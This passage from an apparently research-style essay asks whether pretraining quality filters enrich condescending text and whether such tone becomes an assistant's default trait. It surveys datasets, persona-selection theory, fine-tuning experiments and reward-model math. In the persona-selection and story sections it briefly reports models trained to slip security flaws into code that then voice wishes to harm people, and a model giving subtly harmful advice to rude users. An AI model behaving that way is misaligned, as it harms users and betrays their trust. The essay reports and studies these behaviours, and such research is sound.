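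Information about Stack Overflow, the programming site in the Stack Exchange network, is less reliable. The site surveys developers every year, but Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that the respondents choose to take part and may not represent developers worldwide. People who read the site but never post can also take the survey, so it is a weak guide to who wrote the popular answers.

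Pew's Reddit figures count everyone who ever uses the site, including people who only read it, so they don't show who writes there. Even a perfect census of writers would not reveal their attitudes. The same engineer may be patient in a Wikipedia article and sarcastic in a comment thread, because the two have different rules and audiences.

A filter's modest preference for one group of writers barely changes a corpus's overall tone. Differences in who writes would likewise have to be large to matter by themselves.

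### Pity and superiority in news stories

*Don't Patronize Me!* (Pérez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2020) examines news stories about vulnerable people for language that shows a superior attitude towards them or depicts them with pity, often with good intentions. Its examples include "They also have the right to love", which grants people a right they already had, and "refugees are wonderful people", which praises a whole group for its hardship. It excludes openly offensive or hateful text. The condescension is towards the people in the story, so the dataset has little bearing on how journalists treat their readers.

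The team took 10,637 paragraphs from a large collection of online news published between 2010 and 2018. Every paragraph contained one of ten keywords, such as "homeless", "refugee", "in need" or "women", and the team chose roughly equal numbers for each keyword in each of 20 English-speaking countries. Two annotators read every paragraph, and a third settled outright disagreements. The team ultimately labelled 995 paragraphs, or 9.4%, as condescending.

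The 9.4% figure applies only to paragraphs that mention certain groups. It is not a base rate for news, because most news stories, such as match reports and company results, never mention these groups in this way. The figure also depends heavily on the keywords. Annotators marked 618 condescending passages in the 1,089 paragraphs with "in need", but only 102 in the 1,085 paragraphs with "immigrant". A different list of keywords could easily have halved the overall figure.

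The choice of countries also limits what we can learn about filters from the dataset. British and American outlets supplied about 10% of the paragraphs, but large outlets from those two countries were the most common sources in the Reddit-linked collection that Gururangan and colleagues examined. A filter that favours those outlets may select text that is more or less condescending than the sample.

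Agreement between the two main annotators was moderate. They gave the same label to 86% of the paragraphs, but most of these were plainly not condescending. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.61 when the team left out paragraphs that either annotator considered borderline. In 590 cases one annotator saw clear condescension and the other saw none. That is more than half the number of paragraphs finally labelled condescending, so stricter or more lenient annotators could have changed the total considerably.

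Some of the condescension comes from people whom journalists quote. *ML_LTU at SemEval-2022 Task 4* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2022) reproduces several labelled paragraphs, including one that quotes a man who called the people of a Pakistani province resilient and added, "i did not see hopelessness on any face". The annotators labelled the whole paragraph, regardless of who was speaking. This matters for the claim that a filter selects the attitudes of journalists, because a reporter can quote a patronising remark in order to expose it. It may not matter for training a model, which learns to predict quotations along with everything else.

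The study shows that condescension gets through professional editing, but not that news contains more of it than other websites do. The dataset has no charity fundraising pages for comparison, and a charity has stronger reasons than a newspaper to present poor people as helpless and donors as their rescuers.

### Comments and replies

Reader comments are closer to the condescending pasta answer, because one person addresses another. Price and colleagues released the Unhealthy Comments Corpus, a dataset of 44,000 comments, in 2020. As Adewumi's team describes it, the labels separate six kinds of unhealthy comment:

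- hostile
- antagonistic, insulting, provocative or trolling
- dismissive
- condescending or patronising
- sarcastic
- unfairly generalising

This division is more useful than a single toxicity score, since a comment can be sarcastic without being hostile or dismissive without being insulting. But the labels are hard to apply. In the original study, BERT recognised condescension with 78% accuracy, while individual annotators averaged 72%. People evidently often disagree with the combined judgment of other readers, so an estimate of how common condescension is would depend on how many readers have to notice it for a comment to count.

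In 2019, Zijian Wang and Christopher Potts released TalkDown, a dataset of paired Reddit comments and replies in which one person may be talking down to another. *PclGPT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) puts its size at about 74,000 pairs from 2006 to 2018, labelled condescending, not condescending or unsure. Wang and Potts tested detectors on an imbalanced version of the data and on a balanced one, which has equal numbers of condescending and other examples by design. The 50% share in the balanced version therefore doesn't show how common condescension is on Reddit.

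Wang and Potts found that models which represent words in context are much better at recognising condescension. For example, "The manual covers this on page one" would help someone who has asked where to begin, but it would be a put-down if the person had just quoted page one and explained why it didn't work. Irony depends on context too, so anyone counting either attitude on a forum needs the whole thread, not isolated comments.

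Wang, Li and colleagues assembled a much larger Reddit collection to train their own detector. They had a language model list more than 500 condescending terms, kept the 379 that passed human checks, and searched for them in an existing dataset of offensive and abusive Reddit posts. After adding some posts without those terms, they had almost 1.1 million entries. The collection's size doesn't show that condescension is common on Reddit, because the team started with posts already selected for abuse.

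In a rare comparison between two sites, the same project's team labelled 18,253 Chinese posts about vulnerable groups from Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, and Weibo, a general social network. Zhihu had a lower share of condescending posts, 23.0% compared with 27.3% on Weibo, which is the opposite of what we would expect if sites where people explain things were especially condescending.

The gap came almost entirely from posts about children and single parents. On Zhihu, 23.1% of posts about children were condescending, compared with 37.3% on Weibo. For posts about single parents, the shares were 23.7% and 36.1%. Without those two groups, the overall shares were nearly equal, at 22.9% and 23.3%. Zhihu had the higher share in posts about older people, 26.0% compared with 21.4%. The comparison therefore doesn't support the idea that explanatory communities are more condescending in general,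 and it only slightly supports the opposite idea.

These shares don't apply to ordinary posts on either site, since the team sought out posts about particular groups. The comparison is also only distantly related to English-language filters. Still, the team labelled posts on the same subjects from both sites in the same way, which makes the comparison more relevant to this question than a large dataset from one site.

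### What the filter takes in

A community's worst behaviour may never reach a reference set. Developers who use Wikipedia as an example of quality want its articles, which follow a neutral house style, while editors argue about those articles on separate talk pages. A study of rude talk-page comments would therefore show something about the editors but little about the text that a classifier learns to score highly.

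Forums are different because a classifier can learn from part of a thread and then score pages that contain the whole thread. DCLM's classifier learned from Reddit posts paired with one popular answer each, so the quarrels further down those threads did not affect its weights. But the forum pages it scores in the web pool may also contain unpopular answers and arguments about what people should have asked. If the friendly explanation at the top earns a page a high score, the arguments below it can enter the training text too.

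| Source | Text likely to serve as an example of quality | Text that may come with a page the filter keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Articles | Little, because arguments are on separate talk pages |
| News sites | Articles | Reader comments, if they remain when the developer extracts the text |
| Forums | Questions and popular answers | Unpopular answers and quarrels |

The talk pages can still enter the training text if a crawler collects them, but the filter scores them on their own content. A forum quarrel gets a higher score when the material around it is good.

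For this reason, studies of the comments beneath technical answers are relevant to forum pages in the web pool, but less so to reference sets. Suppose a forum thread has one patient answer of 300 words and ten comments of 30 words each, two of them scornful. A reader who samples only top answers finds no scorn. A reader who counts comments finds that 20% are scornful, and one who counts all the words except the question finds that 10% are. All three figures are correct, but only the last gives the share of scornful text a model would read if the developer kept the full page.

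### Quality scores and toxicity scores

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) scored documents in C4 and the Pile for quality and toxicity. They used the quality classifier that Google had used for PaLM and GLaM, with Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites as its reference set. Their toxicity classifier, Perspective, was trained on forum comments that annotators had checked for obscenity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. Their version of C4 was made without the "bad words" blocklist.

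Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents had higher quality scores than less toxic ones. They suggest this is because of books, which score well on quality and also contain strong language and sex. Highly toxic documents were also 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as average.

When the team divided the documents by quality instead, high-quality and low-quality text hardly differed in average toxicity. The two results are compatible if highly toxic documents are rare. In an invented pool of 1,000 documents, 20 are highly toxic and score 0.8, while the rest score 0.1. A quality filter keeps 14 of the toxic documents and 490 of the others. Average toxicity is then nearly the same in the kept text (0.12) and the discarded text (0.11), but highly toxic documents make up 2.8% of the kept text, compared with 2% of the pool, an enrichment of 1.4. Comparing averages can therefore hide a filter's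 effect on a rare kind of text, and condescension may well be rare.

Longpre's team also trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered versions of C4. They gave the models prompts likely to draw out offensive text and scored the continuations with Perspective. Removing low-quality documents made the models produce more toxic text. So did removing the highest-quality documents, which is hard to explain if toxicity simply rises with quality. The team concluded that a single quality score cannot account for the pattern.

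In another experiment, they removed one source at a time from the Pile. Toxic output fell by about 6% without books and 5% without OpenWeb, the part of the Pile built from pages linked on Reddit. It rose by about 4% without Wikipedia. Each result comes from one model, and Wikipedia made up only 2% of the data, so the Wikipedia effect in particular could be chance. Still, books and Reddit-linked pages seem to have made the models' output more toxic and Wikipedia less toxic, which is a reason not to treat the trusted sources as one community with one manner.

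None of this measures condescension, because Perspective scores toxicity. Wang, Li and colleagues ran it on English and Chinese datasets of hate speech and of condescending language, and in both languages the condescending text had much lower toxicity scores. They attribute this to vocabulary, since condescending writers often avoid words of attack and may sound sympathetic, as in praise for poor children who keep striving "despite their humble beginnings". The result partly reflects how the data were selected, because the English condescension data came from *Don't Patronize Me!*, which excluded openly hostile text. That exclusion also makes the comparison useful, because it shows how little a toxicity detector responds to condescension without insults.

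In-group contempt is even harder to detect. A witty column about ignorant visitors may contain no insult that Perspective would flag and none of the pity that Pérez-Almendros and colleagues looked for. Both methods could miss it, in which case a combined count of the texts they flag would miss it too.

Detectors trained on condescension can also be unreliable. Adewumi's team trained one on the news paragraphs. It recognised 47.8% of the condescending examples in a test sample and wrongly flagged 3.6% of the others. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 web pages were condescending, it would find 48 of them and wrongly flag about 356 others, so only 12% of its flags would be right. In the news data, where nearly a tenth of the paragraphs were condescending, the same rates would make more than half of its flags right.

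Newer work has not solved the problem. In *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin*, Xiang, Wang and Cortés Lemos (2026) retested the news data with BERT, an old and small model by current standards, which also found about half of the condescending paragraphs. PclGPT, the larger specialised model from Wang, Li and colleagues, did considerably better than BERT-type models and GPT-4. Today's leading models may do better still, though a detector that matches the annotators' labels will also reproduce their uncertainty about borderline cases.

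### Whether edited writing is kinder

Wikipedia seems unlikely to treat its readers with condescension or contempt. Longpre and colleagues found that its text had half the Pile's average profanity score and three times its average quality score. Wikipedia's neutral style leaves little room for remarks about the reader's intelligence, and anyone who finds a contemptuous remark in an article can delete it. Newspaper and textbook editors also have reason to remove insults, since an insulted reader may stop reading. People who write long explanations for strangers on forums are often being generous.

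But editing removes some attitudes more than others. An editor who cuts an insult may leave a paragraph full of pity, because neither the writer nor the editor notices anything wrong with it. Pérez-Almendros and colleagues point out that such condescension is usually unconscious. Suppose 3% of ordinary web pages contain open insults and 1% contain polite condescension, compared with 0.5% and 2% of edited articles. The edited articles are gentler overall, but a filter that prefers them doubles the rate of polite condescension, and a developer who checked the result with Perspective would still see an improvement.

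Many web pages in the pool are shopping pages or lists, which rarely belittle anyone. So even if encyclopedia editors, journalists and forum regulars are kinder than other people who explain and argue in public, their writing may still contain more condescension than the average page.

Suppose half the documents in a pool are shopping pages and lists with no condescension, and the other half are articles and discussions, 4% of which are condescending. Overall, 2% of the pool is condescending. If 3% of the documents from the favoured sources are condescending, those sources are less condescending than comparable writing, but a filter that keeps only their text still raises the share from 2% to 3%. Keeping other articles and discussions instead would raise it to 4%.

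The counterargument is therefore strongest on open hostility in encyclopedia articles and weakest on polite condescension in news. In forums, its strength depends on the thread, and a single document may contain both a very kind answer to a beginner who asked for simple language and very scornful comments below it.

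## Whether the tone of training text becomes a trait of the model

A model trained on many condescending answers can probably write one, but it may not be condescending by default, when nothing in the conversation calls for it. An assistant might write a sneering reply when a novelist asks for one and still treat everyone else courteously. A filter matters to most users only if it changes how the model behaves by default, and many experiments on training text do not test that.

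### Why prediction can teach an attitude

A model predicts the next token better if it can infer what kind of person is writing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a web forum, where predicting how a discussion continues requires modelling the participants' goals, writing styles and personalities. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) points out that a speaker's traits, values and style stay fairly consistent, so inferring them makes the rest of that speaker's text easier to predict.

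Suppose that 10% of the people who answer questions on a cooking forum are condescending, and that they are 20 times as likely as the others to begin with "As you would know". By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an answer with this opening comes from a condescending writer is:

(0.1 × 20) / (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.69

Suppose also that condescending writers end with a put-down 30% of the time and other writers 1% of the time. A model that used only the forum's averages would give each answer a 3.9% chance of ending with a put-down. A model that used the opening to infer the writer's attitude would give answers that begin this way a 21% chance. The second model would predict put-downs much better, so training favours models that track the writer's attitude.

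Now suppose a filter doubles the share of condescending writers to 20%. When the context gives no clue about the writer, the expected rate of put-downs rises from 3.9% to 6.8%. But after an opening that courteous writers use 20 times as often as condescending ones, the rate rises only from 1.2% to 1.4%. The mix of attitudes in the corpus matters most when the context leaves the writer's character unclear.

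### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Claude's developer, Anthropic, based their persona selection model on an idea they credit to several earlier writers. In their account, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant, and users mostly interact with it.

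The account predicts that post-training on an example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response to that prompt. This helps explain why models trained to slip security flaws into code have gone on to produce statements about wanting to harm people. A person who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious in other ways. The same training does not have this broad effect when the user explicitly requests insecure code, because writing what someone asked for is not a sign of malice.

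There is also evidence from models' internal representations. Marks and colleagues cite research that found sarcasm features that were active when a model processed sarcastic human writing. Strengthening these features made the Assistant sarcastic too. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that representations of traits such as impoliteness form early in pretraining and can still steer the post-trained model.

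Marks and colleagues do not discuss quality filters, but their account has implications for them. In their account, post-training selects a character who is knowledgeable, articulate and helpful. Whether that character is condescending therefore depends on how often condescension accompanies those traits in the corpus, which may differ from how common it is overall. For example, one corpus might have condescension in 2% of all text but 8% of expert explanations, while another has it in 4% of all text and 3% of expert explanations. The second has more condescension overall, but the first is more likely to give the Assistant a condescending manner. An audit that measured only overall enrichment would wrongly rank the second as more likely to do so.

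Courteous examples in post-training are evidence against a character who looks down on the user. They are weaker evidence about how that character regards people outside the conversation, because someone can be polite to the person they are talking to and still look down on others. If the account is right, contempt for outsiders may be more likely to survive post-training than condescension towards users.

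The most relevant experiment that Marks and colleagues cite is by Tice and colleagues, who added descriptions of AI systems behaving badly or well to pretraining data. The finished assistants behaved correspondingly worse or better. But it is more obvious why an assistant would resemble AI systems described in its training data than why it would resemble forum regulars or journalists.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, since post-training may also create behaviour that belongs to no character. They attribute some apparent counterexamples, such as a model's output that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, to the language model failing to portray a competent character. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the account harder to disprove.

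### Which characters an assistant takes after

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested whether assistants pick up traits from human characters. The researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6, an assistant model, on 8,000 short stories in which one person asks another for help. The helper was polite and useful in half the stories, and dismissive and unhelpful in the other half. When told not to do something, one type of helper began talking about bees and the other about crows. The researchers also swapped these habits, in case one habit was easier to learn.

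In ordinary chats unrelated to stories, the assistant showed the helpful character's habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive character's about 10%. It also adopted the habits of sarcastic characters less than those of polite ones, even though the sarcastic characters were helpful.

When the researchers instructed the same models to be dismissive, the dismissive character's habit became the more common one. Training had taught the models both habits, but by default they mainly showed one. Asking a model to be rude therefore shows what it can do, but is a poor guide to how it usually behaves.

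Testing a model only under friendly conditions can also miss unwanted traits. In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, 100 of which showed a helper giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. Similarly, an assistant could be courteous to most people and condescending only to those who ask a naive question.

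The study also provides rare evidence about status. The researchers gave the helpers objects, such as cups and sweatshirts, from either elite universities (Yale, for example) or less prestigious ones. They added the university names last, so the two groups of helpers were otherwise alike. GPT-4.1 adopted the elite helpers' habit in 49.6% of tests and the other helpers' habit in 21.7%. It also shifted towards the elite helpers' views on whether future generations should take priority over people alive today.

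If this carries over to pretraining, high-status writers could influence an assistant more than their share of the corpus suggests. This would apply to their courtesy as well as their condescension. But the stories were artificial, each mentioning university objects five to eight times, and the habits were harmless nonsense (comparisons to otters or octopuses). Still, the results suggest that a helpful expert whose condescension is mild enough to go unnoticed is more likely to influence an assistant than an openly scornful forum regular.

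*Story Imprinting* acknowledges that its findings may conflict with the persona selection model. Most of the models learned to write a story when a user asked for one, and an ordinary assistant can write about someone obsessed with bees. Asking what sort of character would write such a story therefore gives no clear reason to expect the assistant itself to start talking about bees.

### Personality scores after training on specialist text

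The story experiments mostly used a chat format in which a user requests a story. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) used continued pretraining, which continues next-token prediction on more documents. They made 11 variants of the Llama-3-8B base model, each trained on a different mixture of about 68.6 million tokens from the Pile. Each variant then answered a 1,000-item multiple-choice questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits, with scores from 1 to 5.

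| Further training text | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 3.13 | 3.25 | 3.33 | 3.07 | 3.14 |
| Science preprints, mathematics | 2.95 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 3.14 | 2.98 |
| Hacker News, GitHub | 2.93 | 3.13 | 2.91 | 3.11 | 2.87 |
| Company emails, Stack Exchange, Hacker News | 2.84 | 3.22 | 3.10 | 3.08 | 2.99 |
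| Medical grant abstracts, medical papers | 3.05 | 3.06 | 3.13 | 3.05 | 3.03 |
| Classic books | 3.12 | 3.19 | 3.16 | 3.03 | 2.75 |
| Medical papers, Wikipedia | 3.27 | 3.46 | 3.16 | 3.02 | 3.15 |
| Philosophy papers, legal cases | 3.13 | 3.30 | 3.02 | 3.01 | 2.84 |
| Classic books, Wikipedia | 2.88 | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.01 | 3.06 |
| Science preprints, philosophy, medical grants | 3.14 | 3.13 | 3.06 | 2.98 | 2.82 |
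| Stack Exchange, GitHub | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.91 | 2.88 | 2.82 |
| Legal cases | 2.77 | 3.10 | 2.96 | 2.86 | 2.85 |

Agreeableness, which covers kindness and sympathy, is the trait most relevant to condescension. It fell from 3.07 to 2.88 in the variant trained on Stack Exchange and GitHub. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how people write on technical forums. Users there often say "I" and "you", but more to correct one another ("You have a syntax error") than to cooperate, and their mood alternates between frustration and relief. If Wang and colleagues are right, the model has picked up some of the manner of a community that filters favour.

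The paper proposes a link between one linguistic feature and each trait, and claims to establish that such features cause the traits. The following correlations come from its published figures for the 11 variants:

| Feature of the training text | Proposed effect | Correlation with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences that are commands | Higher extraversion | −0.32 |
| Variety of vocabulary | Higher openness | −0.13 |
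| Average sentence length | Higher conscientiousness | +0.34 |
| Variation in sentiment between sentences | Higher neuroticism | −0.32 |
| Impersonal pronouns minus personal ones | Lower agreeableness | −0.09 |

With only 11 variants, a correlation has to reach about 0.6 in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual test. All of these correlations are much weaker than that, and three are in the opposite direction to the one expected.

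Wang and colleagues explain the exceptions by combining features. For example, they attribute the forum variant's low agreeableness to its combination of personal pronouns and varying sentiment. But the variant trained on company emails, Stack Exchange and Hacker News has almost the same values for both features, and its agreeableness is 3.08, slightly higher than the original model's. With five features and 11 variants, a combination that fits any one result is easy to find after the fact. To establish a cause, researchers would have to change one feature of the same text and train again.

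The scores may be mostly noise. Random answers on a five-point scale would average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 1.41, and the original model's agreeableness score was 3.07 with a standard deviation of 1.39. If about 200 of the items measure agreeableness, the forum variant's drop of 0.19 is only about one and a half times its standard error. The variants also had no post-training. A base model answers a questionnaire by continuing the text, so its answers may reflect the wording of the test more than any stable trait.

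### Popular posts and hostile forums

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, found clearer changes, using posts from Twitter (now X). They took four models that had already gone through post-training, continued their pretraining on "junk" posts or comparison posts, and then repeated a small amount of instruction tuning. They defined junk in two ways:

- **Engagement:** Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. Comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no such reactions.
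- **Content:** GPT-4o-mini sorted posts into junk, such as conspiracy theories, clickbait and boasts about an ideal life, and high-quality posts, which served as the comparison.

Each training set had about 1.2 million tokens, with junk making up 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100%. Xing and colleagues measured personality with TRAIT, a multiple-choice test that asks what to do in particular situations. They argue that such a test is more informative than asking models to describe themselves. The table compares scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, after training on comparison posts alone and after training on junk alone.

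| Model | Agreeableness (engagement) | Agreeableness (content) | Psychopathy (engagement) | Psychopathy (content) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 75.3 → 64.3 | 70.6 → 82.0 | 39.7 → 75.7 | 25.8 → 46.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.7 → 82.0 | 84.3 → 85.9 | 0.3 → 1.1 | 0.4 → 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 75.1 → 72.8 | 75.9 → 81.6 | 4.4 → 12.2 | 8.0 → 8.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 81.8 → 79.2 | 80.9 → 83.8 | 0.8 → 2.1 | 0.6 → 1.2 |

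The most striking result is the rise in Llama's psychopathy score from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on popular short posts. Training on the comparison posts alone produced about half of that rise, bringing the score to 39.7. The score also didn't rise steadily with the share of popular short posts. It was 39.3 at 20%, 29.4 at 50% and 74.1 at 80%. In two of the Qwen models, the psychopathy scores stayed close to zero.

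The changes in agreeableness were mostly smaller but more consistent. Engagement junk lowered it in all four models, and content junk raised it in all four. This doesn't fit well with the idea that a model simply absorbs the tone of its training text, because both kinds of junk contained more insults and anger than their comparison posts. Xing's team treats these features as possible contributors to the trait changes, not as proven causes.

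Training on junk also damaged the models' reasoning. Llama's accuracy on difficult science questions was 57.2% after engagement junk and 72.1% after the comparison posts. A model that reasons less carefully might also choose worse answers on a personality test, even if it has not become less kind.

The team then tried to repair Llama with up to 50,000 instruction examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, and, separately, with up to 2.4 million tokens of cleaner web text. Instruction tuning worked better, but even the best repaired models remained 17.3 points below the original on the science questions and 17.4 points worse on a test of whether models comply with harmful requests. The team measured the repair only on reasoning, long texts and safety, so the results do not show whether the personality scores recovered.

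These experiments show that training on ordinary human posts can change a model's answers to personality questions, and that the change can survive a little instruction tuning. They do not show that text from encyclopedias, newspapers or technical forums has this effect, because many of the junk posts are the sort of text a quality filter would discard, and the control posts came from the same website.

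Evidence from pretraining suggests that models pick up open hostility from their training text. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained one-billion-parameter models from scratch on a fixed amount of C4 plus text from 4chan, which is known for abuse. They raised 4chan's share of the data from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained two models at each step. Models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic output.

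This fits the finding by Longpre and colleagues that removing books or Reddit-linked pages made a model's output slightly less toxic. But 4chan differs from C4 in subject, vocabulary and format as well as hostility, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of tone. The 4chan text also gave the models a clearer internal representation of toxicity. When Li's team used that representation to steer the models away from toxic output, those trained with moderate amounts of 4chan text were less toxic than those trained on C4 alone. A model that represents an attitude more clearly can therefore show it less, if developers deliberately suppress it.

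### Values inserted throughout pretraining

Minder and colleagues tested whether values added during pretraining would last until the model became an assistant. They wrote a "constitution", a list of principles for the assistant they wanted, and had a language model comment on documents in the first person, as that assistant. The team inserted these comments into about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus, choosing every document that a classifier rated harmful and an equal amount of harmless text. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training tokens. Each followed a special marker that the team later used to open the assistant's turn in conversations.

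The team trained several versions of a three-billion-parameter model. One had the comments throughout pretraining, another only in the last stage, and a third in both. Two had no comments, and the team prevented one of these from learning to predict the harmful documents. All the versions then had the same post-training.

The versions with comments from the start followed the constitution best and chose the risky option less often in moral dilemmas unlike any in their training. On these dilemmas, the version with comments throughout pretraining did about 19 percentage points better than the one with comments only at the end. The advantage was about 4 points in a smaller model trained on less text.

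Models trained with comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values. All the others, including the one that had not learned from the harmful documents, ranked learning and creativity highest. In this experiment, adding text in the assistant's own voice changed a model's priorities much more than excluding unwanted text did.

Minder's team then checked how well the effects lasted:

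- **Missing examples:** The team removed every post-training example that cited a particular principle. The model with comments throughout pretraining still cited the missing principles at 21% of its usual rate, while the model without comments never cited them.
- **Different post-training:** Varying the share of safety examples from 0% to 60% did not remove the advantage on values.
- **Further training:** Training on 60,000 chemistry examples weakened the values of every version, but the models with comments from the start kept their lead.
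- **Resistance to misuse:** The chemistry training made all versions much easier to trick into answering harmful requests, and early comments gave no clear protection. Mixing in a few of the original safety examples prevented most of the damage.

The advantage on the dilemmas also depended on post-training answers that matched the comments in voice and values. It largely disappeared with the ordinary answers from the source datasets. Minder and colleagues call this necessary connection "persona binding".

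A quality filter creates much less favourable conditions for an attitude to persist. The condescending remarks it lets through come from many unrelated people, and nothing in the text links them to the future assistant. In the team's smaller experiments, adding comments in the third person barely improved how well the model followed the constitution. Scattered condescension may therefore teach a model how certain people talk without affecting how the assistant talks, unless the post-training answers resemble those people's writing.

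The experiment also concerned values rather than manners, and a model could come to rank truthfulness first and still be patronising. The team measured values by the probabilities that the models gave to listed options, because models this small often hedged or refused when answering freely.

### Changing tone while keeping content fixed

The most direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on polite versions of a set of documents and the other on condescending versions. No published experiment appears to have done this in pretraining, although several have changed tone in other ways.

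*Mind Your Tone* (2026) measured how accurately already trained models answered questions of varying politeness. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned five models to be warmer. The warmer models made more factual errors and more often agreed with users' false beliefs. Myntti and colleagues trained models on single registers but did not test how polite the models were.

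One of the *Story Imprinting* experiments comes closer to testing whether tone becomes a trait. It kept the characters' dialogue fixed, including a helper's good advice, and changed only the narration, so that the helper's body language suggested a liking or a dislike for work on spreadsheets. After training on neutral narration, Kimi-K2.6 chose a spreadsheet task over an emotional-support task 43% of the time. The figure was 66% after stories that suggested a liking for spreadsheets and 16% after stories that suggested a dislike. A model can evidently pick up an attitude that nobody in the text states. But Kimi-K2.6 was fine-tuned on 4,000 stories written for the purpose, and the attitude was towards a task, not a person.

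Producing two versions of a real corpus that differ only in tone would be difficult. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), a language model rewrote more than 15,000 pieces of forum-style advice, with instructions to change the register but keep the verdict and the stance. Only 36.5% of the rewrites kept the same persona. Many of the stoical replies became comforting, and the median length rose from 51 words to 116. If a pretraining experiment used rewrites like these, any difference between the models could come from the changed advice or the extra length instead of the tone.

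## Whether post-training removes what pretraining put in

Filters choose text for pretraining, but users talk to models that have also been through post-training. If post-training replaces the manner a model picked up from the web, a filter that doubled the share of condescending text would make little difference to users. There is good evidence for part of this argument, mainly that post-training replaces visible style.

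### The case that post-training decides manner

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early version of this view, the "superficial alignment hypothesis". It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining. Alignment, the paper's term for post-training, then teaches the model which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people, meaning which of the many ways it can already write. If that is right, a small number of examples should be enough for post-training.

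Zhou's team fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, with no preference judgments. Crowd workers judged its answers to 300 prompts at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human preferences, in 65%. Only 13 of the training examples dealt with harmful requests, yet the model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts.

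The team chose the examples partly for tone. They wrote 200 of the answers themselves, in a uniform style suited to an assistant, and dropped Stack Exchange answers written in the first person. They picked their Reddit examples by hand instead of relying on votes, because "witty, sarcastic comments" often beat serious ones. That observation is the team's impression rather than a count, but it may also apply to the top-voted Reddit answers in DCLM's reference set. Those answers came from the forum Explain Like I'm Five, which may attract fewer jokes than Reddit as a whole.

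Later work supports the hypothesis as it applies to manners. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that isolating the shallow part of what alignment changes and adding only that to base models made them safe and removed toxic output, but did not bring them level with aligned models on mathematics problems. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that training on example answers sets the values a model expresses, and that these persist through later stages. Widely used preference data changed them little, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed similar values. When the researchers widened the difference, preference training could override the earlier values. Reinhart and colleagues' comparison of base and tuned Llama models also fits the hypothesis, since tuning changed the models' grammar a great deal.

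Critics have mainly attacked the claim about abilities. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification", because reasoning keeps improving with more post-training examples. This does not count against the claim about style. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes a more relevant complaint, that nobody has defined terms such as "subdistribution of formats". A format could mean bullet points, politeness towards the user, or an attitude to people outside the conversation. The crowd workers in the LIMA study chose the better answer overall and did not rate condescension, so the study provides little evidence about such attitudes.

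### What a reward does to an existing tendency

Many developers also use a reward model, which scores answers and is usually a language model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. They train the assistant to earn high scores without moving too far from the model they started with. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the ideal result:

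p_after(y | x) = p_before(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is an answer, r is the reward, β sets how strongly the reward counts, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that all courteous answers to a prompt earn one reward and all condescending answers earn another. Dividing the formula for condescending answers by the formula for courteous ones cancels Z(x) and leaves:

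odds of condescension after = odds before × exp(β · (r_condescending − r_courteous))

So reward training multiplies the odds by a factor that depends only on the rewards. The table applies this to two invented models. Before reward training, the first gives condescending answers 2% of the time, and the second, whose filter favoured condescending text, gives them 4% of the time.

| Effect of the reward on the odds | First model afterwards | Second model afterwards |
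|---|---|---|
| Divides them by 100 | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| Leaves them unchanged | 2% | 4% |
| Triples them | 5.8% | 11.1% |

The top row best supports the view that filters hardly matter. The second model still gives condescending answers twice as often as the first, but the difference is two answers in 10,000. In the middle row, users see the filter's full effect.

Which row applies depends on whether the people or programs that judge answers detect condescension and mark it down. They surely detect open insults. They are less certain to detect polite condescension, since the annotators of *Don't Patronize Me!* often disagreed about it in news stories. Real training only approximates the formula and may treat condescension differently in different kinds of conversation.

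### Differences that survive the same post-training

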